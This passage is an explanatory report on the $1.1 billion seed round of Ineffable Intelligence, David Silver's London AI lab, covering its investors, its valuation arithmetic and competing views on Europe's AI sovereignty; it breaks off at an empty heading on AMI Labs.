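# Ineffable Intelligence's funding and Europe's place in the frontier AI race

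## The company, its April 2026 round and the February news

Ineffable Intelligence is an artificial intelligence company in London. The computer scientist David Silver founded it after a long career at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. It aims to build a system that surpasses human abilities by learning from its own experience. On 27 April 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.1 billion in the largest seed round in European history, counting the United Kingdom as part of Europe. Two American venture capital firms led the round, and the British state contributed a small part of the money.

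The sum matters to people outside the company because Ineffable is a frontier lab, a company trying to build the most capable general AI systems. The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, and Google DeepMind, which is based in London and American-owned. In the past few years, researchers have left these companies and Meta to start their own labs, including Ineffable, which the press calls neolabs. Commentators and ministers have since treated Ineffable's raise as evidence about whether Europe can have such labs too.

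### Silver and the superlearner

Silver was among DeepMind's first employees and knew Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, from university, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). He is best known for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. He later worked on AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, and MuZero, which mastered games without being given the rules. He also worked on AlphaStar, which beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II, and AlphaProof, which solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced Gemini, Google's family of language models, so he has worked on the kind of model he doubts. He remains a professor at University College London.

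Most of that work used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward that scores the result, and adjusts itself to make actions that earned more reward more likely. In Go, the action is a move and the reward comes from winning, so nobody has to show the system what a good move looks like. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, with some reinforcement learning afterwards, and Silver argues that this ties them to what people already know. Ineffable wants to use no human text at all. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin's account for Sequoia Capital, one of the two lead investors, says the "superlearner" would have no pre-training and nobody to imitate, and would acquire everything from motor skills to scientific discoveries by acting in an environment and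 learning from the consequences. Their precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a version of the Go program that learned only by playing against itself. They report a rise from about 3,700 to more than 5,000 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. With a gap that large, the weaker player would be expected to win less than one game in a thousand. However, most of what a superlearner would have to learn lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of Go.

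### The round in figures

A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. Later rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on. The name refers to the order of the sale, not its size, so a round of more than a billion dollars can be a seed round, although seed rounds are usually small. For comparison, the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* puts the typical investment of its new fund for young AI companies at £1 million to £10 million.

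A round normally has a lead investor, who negotiates the price and terms and usually puts in one of the largest sums. Other investors then decide whether to buy on those terms. Sequoia and Lightspeed Venture Partners, both American firms, co-led this round. Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) announced the firm's role.

Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised the company, gives the valuation as $5.1 billion "post-money", which means with the new money included. The "pre-money" valuation, without the $1.1 billion, is $4.0 billion. Suppose the existing owners held 4 million shares and the investors paid $1,000 for each new one. The $1.1 billion would buy 1.1 million new shares, and the investors would own 1.1 million of the 5.1 million total, or about 21.6% of the company. That percentage holds for Ineffable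 only if the whole $1.1 billion went on new shares at the headline price, but it is a fair first estimate.

The $5.1 billion valuation is calculated by applying the share price paid for roughly a fifth of the company to all of its shares, including those of a founder who was not selling. Nobody paid or offered $5.1 billion. The valuations of Mistral and OpenAI below are calculated the same way.

### From incorporation to the close

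Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and technology investor, set up Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025, according to records from Companies House, the British company register, used in Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026). CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a page of repackaged register data, gives the date as 19 November. Silver became a director on 16 January 2026. A month later Rose had ceased to be a "person with significant control", which in British company law means, roughly, someone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes, and in July he left the board. The company told Kahn that Rose is a friend who helped Silver get it running, and that Silver does not regard him as a cofounder. SiliconANGLE's *New AI startup Ineffable Intelligence reportedly raising $1B funding round* (2026) credits Silver with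 founding the company in November, which is fair in that the project was his, but it was Rose who filed the papers.

Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture firm Flying Fish, approached Silver in early 2024 to learn about new work in reinforcement learning and to put the firm in a position to invest if he ever left DeepMind. Kahn reports that Flying Fish made the first investment in Ineffable. Gorham later joined the company.

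Press accounts differ by a few weeks on when Silver left DeepMind. Dharampal-Hornby (2026) writes in *Ex-DeepMind scientist seeks $1bn for ‘superhuman intelligence’ startup* that he left in late 2025. Kahn reported on 30 January that Silver had been on sabbatical for some months and never formally returned, and that DeepMind told its staff of his departure in January, which would explain the difference. Kahn added that the new company was recruiting researchers and seeking venture capital.

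On 17 February the Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the deal, reported that Silver was raising $1 billion at a valuation of around $4 billion. It said that Sequoia was leading the round and that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were considering whether to join. The report was mostly right. The round closed a little larger, with Lightspeed as second lead, and Nvidia and Google both invested. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank that also invested, has not named Microsoft among the investors.

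The company's valuation probably did not change between February and April 2026, although the reported figure rose from $4 billion to $5.1 billion in ten weeks. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* treats the February figure as pre-money, and adding the $1.1 billion of new money gives the April figure. If that is right, the investors settled the price by mid-February and spent the following weeks filling the round.

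The announcement came on 27 April, but the company had begun issuing shares before then. CorpSignals lists allotments of new shares on 12 March, 7 April and 8 May, though the dates alone do not show how much money came with each or whether all of them belonged to this round. The company was five months old. It had no product, revenue or public roadmap, as The Next Web pointed out, and its central technical claim was untested outside games and similarly bounded problems. Investors could assess only Silver's record, the team he might attract and the plausibility of the idea. The round is therefore good evidence of what investors will pay for a researcher of his standing, but much weaker evidence of what the company can do.

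### Semafor's item of 18 February

The day after the Financial Times report, Semafor's *European companies look to catch up in the AI race* (2026) presented Silver's planned raise and Mistral AI's first acquisition as signs of European ambition. Silver was seeking $1 billion in what would be Europe's largest seed round to date, as investors rushed to find competitors to the American and Chinese giants. Mistral, a French developer of language models, was founded in 2023 by Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, and two former Meta researchers. It had bought a Parisian AI infrastructure company as it tried to grow from a maker of models into a one-stop shop.

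Mistral had models on the market and was spending money to widen what it could sell. Ineffable had nothing to sell, and in February it was still raising its billion dollars, according to a newspaper's unnamed sources. Both news items involved a European company acting on a scale more usual in the United States.

Semafor added a caveat on that point, writing that Europe "remains way behind Silicon Valley". Mistral's $14 billion valuation made it Europe's largest AI firm, but was barely 2% of OpenAI's estimated worth. The item does not give the OpenAI figure, but the comparison implies about $700 billion. Because "barely 2%" is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 1.9% to 2.1%, which would put OpenAI between about $670 billion and $740 billion.

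Ineffable is smaller still. Its $5.1 billion valuation is about 0.7% of $700 billion, and the $1.1 billion it received is about 0.16%. Valuations are based on the price investors last paid for shares and reflect what they expect companies to earn, so these ratios are a poor guide to how good anyone's models are. Valuations do affect how much a company can raise without its owners giving up most of it. A firm worth $700 billion can raise $14 billion, Mistral's entire February valuation, by selling about 2% of itself. The figures are also out of date, since Mistral alone raised another €3 billion in September.

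### The standing of the record

Ineffable's round is the largest seed round in Europe. It is not the largest in the world, and was not when it closed.

Several sources for the claim that this was Europe's largest seed round have an interest in it. Quartz attributes the claim to Ineffable itself, as does Muvija M, who covered the close for Reuters. Cooley, which repeats it, is the company's law firm, and the British Business Bank, which calls the round the largest European seed "in history", is a shareholder. Better support comes from Semafor and Dharampal-Hornby, who have nothing to gain. Both wrote in February, before there was any press release, that a $1 billion round could be Europe's biggest ever, which suggests that no earlier round was as large. Tech.eu's *AI funding in 2026* (2026), which tallies European AI companies' funding up to 18 November, lists Ineffable's €936 million as the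 largest seed round of the year.

The second-largest round on Tech.eu's list, at €885 million, came within 6% of Ineffable's. Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, closed that round in March. It had been in talks for about €500 million in February, according to Dharampal-Hornby. The two rounds account for about three quarters of the €2.4 billion that Tech.eu counts as seed money for European AI companies in 2026. All the others together raised around €600 million, so the year's seed total mostly reflects investment in two famous researchers' companies rather than health across the continent.

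Two later deals do not break the record. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* that the Italian company Domyn had raised about $1.1 billion. Roughly 90% of that was debt, which gives the lender no shares, so only about $110 million could count towards a record for share sales. In September, Emulate, a startup from former DeepMind researchers, was in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina (2026) in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*. Even the full $700 million would be well below Ineffable's total.

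By Tech.eu's count, no European AI seed round had exceeded Ineffable's by 18 November. The count leaves out other industries and the weeks since, but any larger round would have exceeded a billion dollars and is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

The figure is less remarkable in the United States. The American Bazaar reported that Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised a $2 billion seed round in 2025, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The round valued the company at $12 billion, including the new money. Thinking Machines therefore raised nearly twice as much as Ineffable while selling a smaller share of itself, about a sixth compared with Ineffable's fifth or more.

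The newest example is Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started with three colleagues in August 2026 to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. On 2 December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had closed a $1.2 billion seed round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. A Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026), gives the same sum. Discovery Loop had 43 people at the time. Two of its investors, Lightspeed and Google's parent company Alphabet, had also backed Ineffable, Alphabet through Google.

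## Four views of what the raise shows

Ministers, investors and founders disagree about what American funding of European AI means. The British government presents Ineffable as a step towards Britain making its own AI. The technology group Prosus argues that Europe starts the companies and Americans end up owning them. American investors in Europe see their own arrival as a sign that European companies are good. Mistral's executives care most about who holds the models and the data centres. Only the British officials were speaking about Ineffable. The others were discussing European AI in general, so applying their arguments to Ineffable is an inference.

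### Britain as an "AI maker"

Liz Kendall, Science and Technology Secretary when the round closed, said the state's investment underlined its determination that Britain should not be "just an AI taker but an AI maker". She presumably meant that a taker buys AI systems from other countries on their terms. The UK government called domestic AI capability essential to national security and economic power.

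The officials base their case on the founder and where he works. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was delighted that Silver was building his company "right here in the UK", and described British AI as "the best talent, backed by exceptional state capacity". Charlotte Lawrence, who runs direct equity investment at the British Business Bank, called Silver "a generational talent" whose company might transform science and technology.

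Josephine Kant is head of ventures at the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the Sovereign AI Fund, the government's £500 million venture fund for AI companies. Kant said that very few founders could credibly try to build a superlearner, and that the unit's job is to make sure people with that ambition "never have to choose between it and their home".

That helps to explain why a government would buy a small stake in a round that private investors were already filling. A founder with Silver's record can raise money in many places, but he might still leave if chips or foreign staff were easier to get elsewhere, and a state has some influence over both. Sovereign AI (2026) says that start-ups including Ineffable get capital, access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers, visas and "the unique levers of the British state". By the day of the announcement, the unit was backing eight companies but buying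 shares in only two, Ineffable and the AI infrastructure company Callosum. The other six were getting supercomputer time. The unit also obtained a right of first refusal from several of them, which lets it invest before the company turns to others.

American investment does not weaken this view. The government's announcement does not mention Sequoia or Lightspeed, and none of the four officials discussed who would own the company. They judge it by whether it is built and anchored in Britain. If Ineffable hires and trains people in London, some of them will probably start companies there later, as Silver did after DeepMind. Britain would gain from that even if most of the profits went abroad.

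### European founders, American owners

Prosus, an Amsterdam-based technology investor, gives the summary "Europe incubates; the US captures" in *Europe is AI's invisible giant* (2026), which announces a report it wrote with the data firm Dealroom. Prosus also published the relevant chapter, "The startup paradox", separately.

Dealroom and Prosus' *State of AI in Europe* (2026) finds that Europe and the United States each produce about 900 AI start-ups a year and each have about 325,000 AI workers, and that young companies on the two sides raise similar sums. But when a company needs hundreds of millions of dollars to expand, European funds invest far less, so American firms lead most of the large rounds. The report concludes that the profits and "long-term strategic control flow back to the USA". Prosus blames a shortage of capital and ambition, not talent. It adds that Europeans have plenty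 of savings but put them into the largest American technology companies and American venture funds, which use the money to buy European start-ups and hire European researchers.

A single funding round rarely transfers control of a company, and Ineffable's sold roughly a fifth of it. But frontier labs raise money repeatedly, and each sale of new shares reduces the original owners' stake. For example, if a company sold new shares amounting to 20% of itself in each of four rounds, the original owners would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of it, or about 41%, and the new investors would hold the other 59%. If investors from one country held nearly all of that 59%, they would have a majority without having bought control in any single deal. Dealroom and Prosus count who led each round, which is weaker evidence of ownership than a count of who holds the shares, so their figures don't fully support their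 slogan "America Owns Them."

Pärson (2026), a European investor and partner at the venture firm Northzone, made a similar case five days before Ineffable's announcement. He wrote in *Europe has the talent and funding to win at AI* that European founders grow on capital that "comes with strings attached". He argued that "sovereignty is a polite fiction" when a start-up's cloud computing, route to customers and later investors are all American. He traced these conditions to seven companies: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia.

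Two of those seven, Nvidia and Alphabet, are shareholders in Ineffable. Alphabet also owns a competing lab, DeepMind, which fits Pärson's complaint that European start-ups depend on companies that are increasingly their rivals. His argument applies less directly to the two lead investors, Sequoia and Lightspeed, which are not on his list. His article discloses that Northzone holds stakes in European technology companies that might benefit from the policies he proposes.

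Ineffable fits Prosus's argument poorly. The report, published six weeks before the round closed, lists Silver's planned $1 billion among Europe's record seed rounds, as a sign that European AI is about to break out. It also says the American takeover happens at the later stages, but American firms led Ineffable's seed round. A closer parallel in the report is General Intuition, which builds world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment will change). It had a $500 million offer from OpenAI and raised a seed round of about $135 million, mainly from American investors. Dealroom and Prosus use it to ask whether Europe is destined to be "an incubator for American giants".

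### American investors in Europe

Tom Hussey, a London partner at the New York investment firm Brighton Park Capital, sees the same flow of money as good news. He told Krudy, in *Sequoia's London Exit Not a Sign US Investors Are Souring on Europe*, that the United States has long been ahead, but Europe "is heading on the same trajectory of entrepreneurial innovation". Brighton Park opened its London office in 2025 because it had missed European deals for lack of local staff. Investors like these could back American companies instead, so their competition for European ones is some evidence that those companies are worth investing in.

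Hussey also thinks American funds can help start-ups beyond providing capital, because they have often seen a trend play out at home first and can guide companies that want to sell in the United States. Jonathan Drillings of Riverside Acceleration Capital, another American firm, similarly said it could be "a valuable partner", especially to companies thinking of moving to the United States.

Rory Blundell, who runs Gravitee, a company that helps businesses manage and secure AI agents, said he was looking for investors willing to "swing for the fences", accepting a high risk of failure for a chance of a very large success. He said Europe has the money but companies like his cannot easily get it. Ineffable, which had no product, needed such investors even more than Gravitee does.

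None of these people says that the origin of the money is unimportant, and Hussey and Drillings come closer to saying that American money is better for some purposes because of the experience that comes with it. They were also talking about fairly ordinary growth companies. Brighton Park's recent European investments include software for checking property purchases and for running care homes, which a country can let foreigners own without much worry about its security. Extending their view to frontier AI would need a further argument, which neither of them offers.

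Navina Rajan of the data firm PitchBook told Krudy that European valuations tend to be lower, so some American investors may also be coming for the price. Gravitee, which has French roots, moved to the United States in 2024, the kind of outcome Prosus warns about.

Carl Fritjofsson, who runs the San Francisco office of the Swedish venture firm Creandum, focuses on customers. He told Lazarus (2026), in *The AI boom is pulling Europe’s hottest startups to the U.S*, that founders are crossing the Atlantic sooner because "there is more demand in the U.S. today than there is in Europe". He thinks lighter American regulation of AI has attracted founders more than visa problems have deterred them. He also says talent moves both ways, with many researchers eventually building companies back in Europe. If he is right, American demand can draw a European company to the U.S. regardless of who owns its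 shares. Ineffable does not face that pull because it has nothing to sell yet.

### Owning the models and the data centres

In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (eNCA, 2026). Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, regarded this as proof of what he had been telling customers. His advice, in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026), was to "make sure that you can actually own that technology" so that nobody can turn it off overnight. Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, made the same point in September in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* (Landauro and Howcroft). He said that politics had already affected access to AI and that "it's important that you make sure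 that you maintain access", but he did not say who should own the provider.

Mistral's answer is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters a customer can download and run. A business that reaches a model over the internet loses it when the provider, or the provider's government, stops the service. A business that has the parameters on its own machines can keep using them even if the developer changes hands. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* defines sovereign AI as four kinds of control:

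- data that stay inside the organisation
- models that it can control and adapt
- computing power that is private and predictable
- working systems that it can fully control and audit

Shareholders' nationality is not among them, and the same statement presents investors from Europe, Asia and North America as an endorsement. Mensch was blunter in Forbes' *How France’s Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* (2026), where he rejected "the Europe-versus-America prism" and said the real divide was between open-source and closed-source models.

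He gave the economic side of the argument under oath in May, to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he expected Europe to be spending about €1 trillion a year on AI, the equivalent of 10% of its wage bill, within three or four years. If foreign companies supply the AI, that money will pay for research elsewhere. Hosting their data centres would not help much, because he estimated that electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of producing AI output. If Europe supplied only the power, it would lose the other 90% of the value. He also expected the richest companies to claim France's spare electricity within two years, after which anyone else would have to wait for new power stations.

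Mensch does not want Europe to cut itself off. When asked whether Europe could compete without depending on outsiders, he said "obviously no". He sees sovereignty as bargaining power. A continent that imports all its digital services has nothing to withhold in a dispute, but it gains leverage by making some of them and exporting a few.

Ownership still matters to him. He told the inquiry that very large data centres need foreign investors because nobody in Europe's capital markets can supply such sums, but he made guaranteed control and good governance conditions of that investment. Developments Today's *Europe’s AI sovereignty debate reaches the defense stack* reports that he also told the hearing that Americans held less than 30% of Mistral, and that the company had wanted European capital but could not find enough. In November he called Europe the "natural place" for Mistral to list its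 shares. He therefore accepts foreign shareholders as long as they do not control the company.

Mistral sells independence, so it has a commercial reason to define the word as it does. It also lacks some of what it recommends. Nolan notes that the company still relies to some extent on American chips and cloud computing. If the US government cut those off, customers could keep running the models they had already downloaded, but those models would soon be outdated, and Mistral would struggle to train better ones.

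### Where the views fit together

These views are largely compatible. Kendall is discussing where people build AI and Prosus who owns the result, and a company can do all its work in London even if Californian investors own most of it. Hussey's belief that American money follows good companies contradicts neither claim, and Dealroom and Prosus themselves call London "Europe's undisputed AI capital".

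The views of Prosus and Mistral overlap even more. Dealroom and Prosus want "more Mistrals" and more local computing power. Mistral AI complains in its policy paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, that too many European start-ups end up "acquired by non-European companies". Pärson worries as much about infrastructure as about investors. The British government also addresses part of Mensch's concern by offering start-ups supercomputer time, although this does not give the start-ups' customers control of anything.

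The same outcome could meet some of the four standards and fail others. Suppose that in 2030 Ineffable has a working superlearner and a thousand staff in London, that Americans own most of its shares, and that customers can use the system only over the internet. Britain would have become an AI maker in Kendall's sense, and Hussey's confidence in European companies would look justified. For Prosus, it would be one more company that Europe grew and America owns. It would fail Mensch's standard because customers would still depend on a provider that could cut them off. If the company had instead moved to California and let anyone download its model, European users would have much of the independence Mensch recommends, but the British government would have lost what it paid for.

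### The questions in dispute

Six questions separate these positions, and evidence can at least narrow most of them.

- **Whose money was it?** American firms led the round, but leading is different from supplying all the cash. Prosus's argument is stronger if most of the $1.1 billion was American, and Kant's is stronger if the British contribution affected what Silver did.
- **Is that pattern typical?** If other European frontier labs raise their largest rounds from Europeans, Ineffable is a poor example of dependence.
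- **Could European money have replaced it?** Prosus says the savings exist and are in the wrong place. Blundell says the money is there but hard to reach. Mensch says that, for the largest data centres, nobody in Europe's capital markets can provide it.
- **What does London add?** The ministers' case needs Britain to offer Silver something that he could not easily get elsewhere. If he would have stayed anyway, the state's help achieved less.
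- **What can foreign investors and suppliers control?** Pärson writes of strings and Prosus of strategic control, but neither sets out which legal rights or contracts would give an American shareholder power over a European lab. A supplier of chips might have more power than an investor.
- **Does any of it close the gap with the leading labs?** A lab can be based in Europe, owned by Europeans and open with its models, and still be well behind. Mistral's technology trails its American and Chinese competitors, as eNCA notes, and Ineffable has yet to show that a superlearner works.

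## Who supplied the $1.1 billion

American firms probably supplied most of the money, but no published figures confirm it. Of the thirteen institutions in the round, only the British Business Bank has said how much it invested, and its $20 million was less than 2% of the total.

### The investors

Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) gives the fullest list, with the thirteen institutions and some unnamed "strategic angels" (wealthy people who invest their own money). BeBeez's *Ineffable Intelligence lands historic $1.1 billion Seed round at $5.1 billion valuation* (2026) has the same names in the same order, so both lists probably come from the company's own announcement. The British Business Bank leaves out the Wellcome Trust, a British charitable foundation that funds health research, but the Bank was only giving examples of its fellow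 investors, so its version does not conflict with the fuller list.

Law firms have confirmed some of the investors. Goodwin advised Lightspeed, which it says manages more than $40 billion (Goodwin, 2026), and Ashurst advised Google. Neither firm says how much its client invested.

| Investor | Base | Type | Known sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital (co-lead) | California | Venture capital firm | Undisclosed |
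| Lightspeed Venture Partners (co-lead) | California | Venture capital firm | Undisclosed |
| Nvidia | California | Chip designer, investing through its venture arm | At least $250 million, as reported by The Next Web |
| Google | California | Technology company | Undisclosed |
| BOND | California | Technology investment firm | Undisclosed |
| Flying Fish | Seattle | Venture capital firm for very young AI companies | Undisclosed |
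| DST Global | Offices on several continents | Technology investment firm | Undisclosed |
| Index Ventures | London and San Francisco | Venture capital firm | Undisclosed |
| Evantic Capital | London | Venture capital firm, founded in 2025 | Undisclosed |
| EQT Ventures | Stockholm | Venture arm of the investment firm EQT | Undisclosed |
| Wellcome Trust | London | Charitable foundation | Undisclosed |
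| British Business Bank | Sheffield | State-owned development bank | $20 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund | United Kingdom | Government venture fund | Undisclosed |

### The known sums and what they bought

The Next Web reported that Nvidia's venture arm contributed at least $250 million, which would be about 23% of the round. That is the largest sum reported for any investor, but The Next Web didn't say where the figure came from. Quartz also reported it, citing The Next Web, so there is no independent confirmation.

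If the whole round bought 21.6% of the company, as estimated earlier, Nvidia's $250 million would have bought about 4.9%. The British Business Bank's $20 million was 1.8% of the round and would have bought about 0.4% of the company.

The Bank invested through British Patient Capital, a commercial subsidiary that also manages money for outside investors. But the Bank describes the $20 million as its own investment, so it is reasonable to treat all of it as state money.

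The Sovereign AI Fund's money came on top of that. The UK government will not give the amount, which it regards as commercially sensitive. UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round* converts $20 million to £14.8 million, which implies an exchange rate of about $1.35 to the pound. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the fund paid £10 million, the top of its usual range:

- £10 million is about $13.5 million.
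- With the Bank's $20 million, the state's total is $33.5 million.
- That is about 3% of the round and 0.7% of the company.

If the fund paid only £1 million, the bottom of that range, the state's part of the round falls to 1.9%.

Like the 21.6%, these ownership percentages assume that all the money bought new shares on equal terms. Early backers often get better terms. An investor whose money converted into shares at a 20% discount would hold 25% more shares than this calculation gives.

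The fund may also have invested more than its usual range, since the government says that "every company's circumstances will be different" and a billion-dollar seed round is unusual. But for the state to have supplied even a tenth of the round, the fund would have had to go far above that range and invest about £67 million, more than an eighth of its total funds. Any influence the government had on Silver's decision to build in London is therefore unlikely to have come from the size of its investment.

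### How a Seattle firm wrote the first cheque

The company's first money also came from an American firm, a small one called Flying Fish. It managed less than $250 million in total when it backed Silver, according to GeekWire, whose account relies mainly on Frank Chang, the firm's managing director. Flying Fish invested about four months before the April announcement, around the turn of the year, when Silver was just becoming a director of Ineffable.

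The connection began in 2020, when Flying Fish became one of the first investors in Phaidra, a Seattle AI company whose founders included two former DeepMind engineers, Jim Gao and Vedavyas Panneershelvam. The firm's partners got to know other DeepMind researchers through them. The partners often flew to London and held so many dinners there that founders compared invitations in a WhatsApp group for former DeepMind staff, Chang was told.

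Accounts differ on when Heather Gorham approached Silver on the firm's behalf. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, dates it to early 2024, citing GeekWire. But according to GeekWire's own article, Gorham wrote to Silver after he published "The Era of Experience", a 2025 paper that argued AI had nearly exhausted what it could learn from human data. On either date, Gorham and Chang were talking to Silver about recruiting and strategy as well as money well before the large investors got involved.

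They also agreed with him about the technology. Chang thinks language models, however powerful, cannot reach superintelligence, and said many investors believe the opposite. This made a company that rejected the dominant method attractive to Flying Fish. Chang argued that a price above $5 billion would still be worth paying if Ineffable's system far surpassed language models.

Flying Fish invested again in the $1.1 billion round, making the largest investment in its ten-year history. Chang would not give the amount. The investment was too large for the firm's ordinary funds, so Flying Fish raised much of the money through a special purpose vehicle, a separate fund that makes a single investment. Matching the British Business Bank's $20 million would have taken more than 8% of all the money Flying Fish managed.

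Chang has every reason to present the deal as a reward for hard work, and the account doesn't show whether any European firm tried for the same place and failed. But it is evidence against explaining the American lead in such deals simply by Americans having more money. Many European venture firms are larger than Flying Fish, and many of those are near DeepMind's offices. Flying Fish got in first by spending years among the researchers, which a European firm could also have afforded to do.

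### Assigning an investor to a continent

Six of the institutional investors are headquartered in the United States: Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Google, BOND and Flying Fish. EQT Ventures, the Wellcome Trust and the two British state investors are headquartered in Europe. The other three are harder to classify.

Index Ventures began in Geneva but has long operated in both Europe and the United States, with main offices in London and San Francisco. Matt Miller founded Evantic in 2025 (Goodwin, 2026). The firm is based in London but has strong Californian connections, as Miller is an American and a former partner at Sequoia. DST Global has offices in Asia, Europe and the United States. Its founder, Yuri Milner, was born in Moscow, holds Israeli citizenship and lives in California.

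If Index and Evantic count as European, each side has six institutions, and DST Global is on neither. This count doesn't reflect how much each institution invested. Nvidia's reported investment was more than twelve times as large as the British Business Bank's.

Classifying the firms by where the partners who made the deal are based gives a slightly different answer. Sequoia remains American, since Alfred Lin and Sonya Huang flew to London to meet Silver and secure the deal, according to The Next Web. Lightspeed becomes more mixed. Tech.eu names Ravi Mhatre and Raviraj Jain as the firm's partners on the investment, but Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* also names Antoine Moyroud, from its European team. Evantic is European, and Index could be either, depending on which of its partners handled the investment.

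The original source of the money is even harder to establish, because venture capital firms mostly invest on behalf of others and rarely publish a full list of their funds' investors. Pension funds, universities, foundations and rich families commit money to a fund, the firm chooses the companies, and the fund's investors receive most of any profit. Nvidia, Google and the Wellcome Trust are simpler cases because they invest their own money.

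Some of the money from American venture firms is therefore likely to be European. Prosus complains that Europeans put their savings into American venture funds. If, for example, Sequoia invested $250 million and European institutions had supplied a fifth of the fund it used, their share would be $50 million. That is more than the British state's $33.5 million in the earlier illustration, but it would not appear in any list of European investors. Money from European firms can likewise be American, since an American university can invest in a fund that Index runs from London. Similarly, the investors in Flying Fish's special purpose vehicle need not be from Seattle or even from the United States.

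The best test depends on the argument. Prosus says that both the profits and the control of European start-ups go to the United States. Most of a fund's profits go to its investors, wherever they are, but control normally stays with the firm that manages the fund, because it votes the fund's shares. The American share of the profits from Ineffable's round could therefore be smaller than the American share of the control.

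### How much of the money was American

Based on the published figures alone, investors with head offices in the US could have supplied anywhere from 23% to 98% of the money. The share would be about 23% if Nvidia put in exactly $250 million and the other five American investors almost nothing. It would be about 98% if every investor apart from the two British state investors either was American or contributed a trivial sum.

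The low end is not believable. Lead investors usually put in some of the largest sums, so it would be strange if Sequoia and Lightspeed, which led the round, each put in much less than Nvidia, which did not lead it. If Nvidia provided $250 million, the two leads needed to provide only $150 million each for the three to supply $550 million, half of the round, before counting anything from Google, BOND or Flying Fish. If both leads matched Nvidia, the three supplied $750 million, or 68%.

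European investors are unlikely to have supplied most of the $1.1 billion. The state put in $33.5 million, so EQT Ventures, the Wellcome Trust, Index and Evantic, together with the angels and DST Global, would have had to supply more than $516 million. Nothing published rules this out, but it would mean that the two large American firms that led the round left most of the funding to others.

This estimate depends partly on the Nvidia report. Without it, there is no figure from which to calculate an American majority, but one is still likely because the six American investors include both leads and two of the richest companies in the world.

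Ineffable had to file details of each of its three share allotments with the British company register. These filings give the number of shares issued and the price, but not the buyers' names. They could therefore confirm the investors' combined stake of 21.6% and show whether some investors paid less than others, but not how much of the money came from America.

The register's ownership entry gives a rough limit on how much of the company people other than its main owner could hold. In May, CorpSignals listed a single major owner, a British resident with "75%+" of the company who had appeared about four months earlier. This is almost certainly Silver. If he still held at least 75% of the shares after the round, everyone else had at most 25%. The round accounts for 21.6%, which would leave at most 3.4% for Flying Fish's first investment, the staff and anyone else. That is a small share, but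 possible for a company so young. However, the entry predates the three allotments, so Silver's holding may since have fallen below 75%, and the 75% band can refer to votes instead of shares.

Ineffable's first annual confirmation statement, which was due in early December 2026, should name the investors, because a British private company has to list its shareholders there. The Sovereign AI Fund's stake may appear under the name British Technology Investments, since Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, told Parliament that the fund buys shares through that government-owned company. Readers could estimate what each investor paid from the number of shares beside each name. The list would not identify the pension funds, universities and families whose money the venture firms were investing.

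## Who leads the large rounds of other European AI labs

Ineffable's two lead investors were both American. AMI Labs in Paris, the only other European lab known to have closed a billion-dollar seed round, had five leads, three of them European. Emulate, a British lab, was negotiating in September 2026 with two prospective leads, one American and one with roots on both continents. American firms are leads or prospective leads in all three deals, but AMI's round shows that European firms are also willing to lead one of this size.

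| Lab | Date | Sum | Valuation before the new money | Lead investors | Other European investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, Paris | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion | Cathay Innovation, HV Capital, Hiro Capital (European); Greycroft, Bezos Expeditions (American) | Bpifrance, Publicis, the Dassault and Mulliez families |
| Ineffable, London | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $4.0 billion | Sequoia, Lightspeed (American) | EQT Ventures, Wellcome Trust, two British state investors; arguably Index and Evantic |
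| Emulate, UK | In talks, September 2026 | Up to $700 million | $3.0 billion or $3.7 billion | Index (both continents), Lightspeed (American) | Creandum |

### AMI Labs

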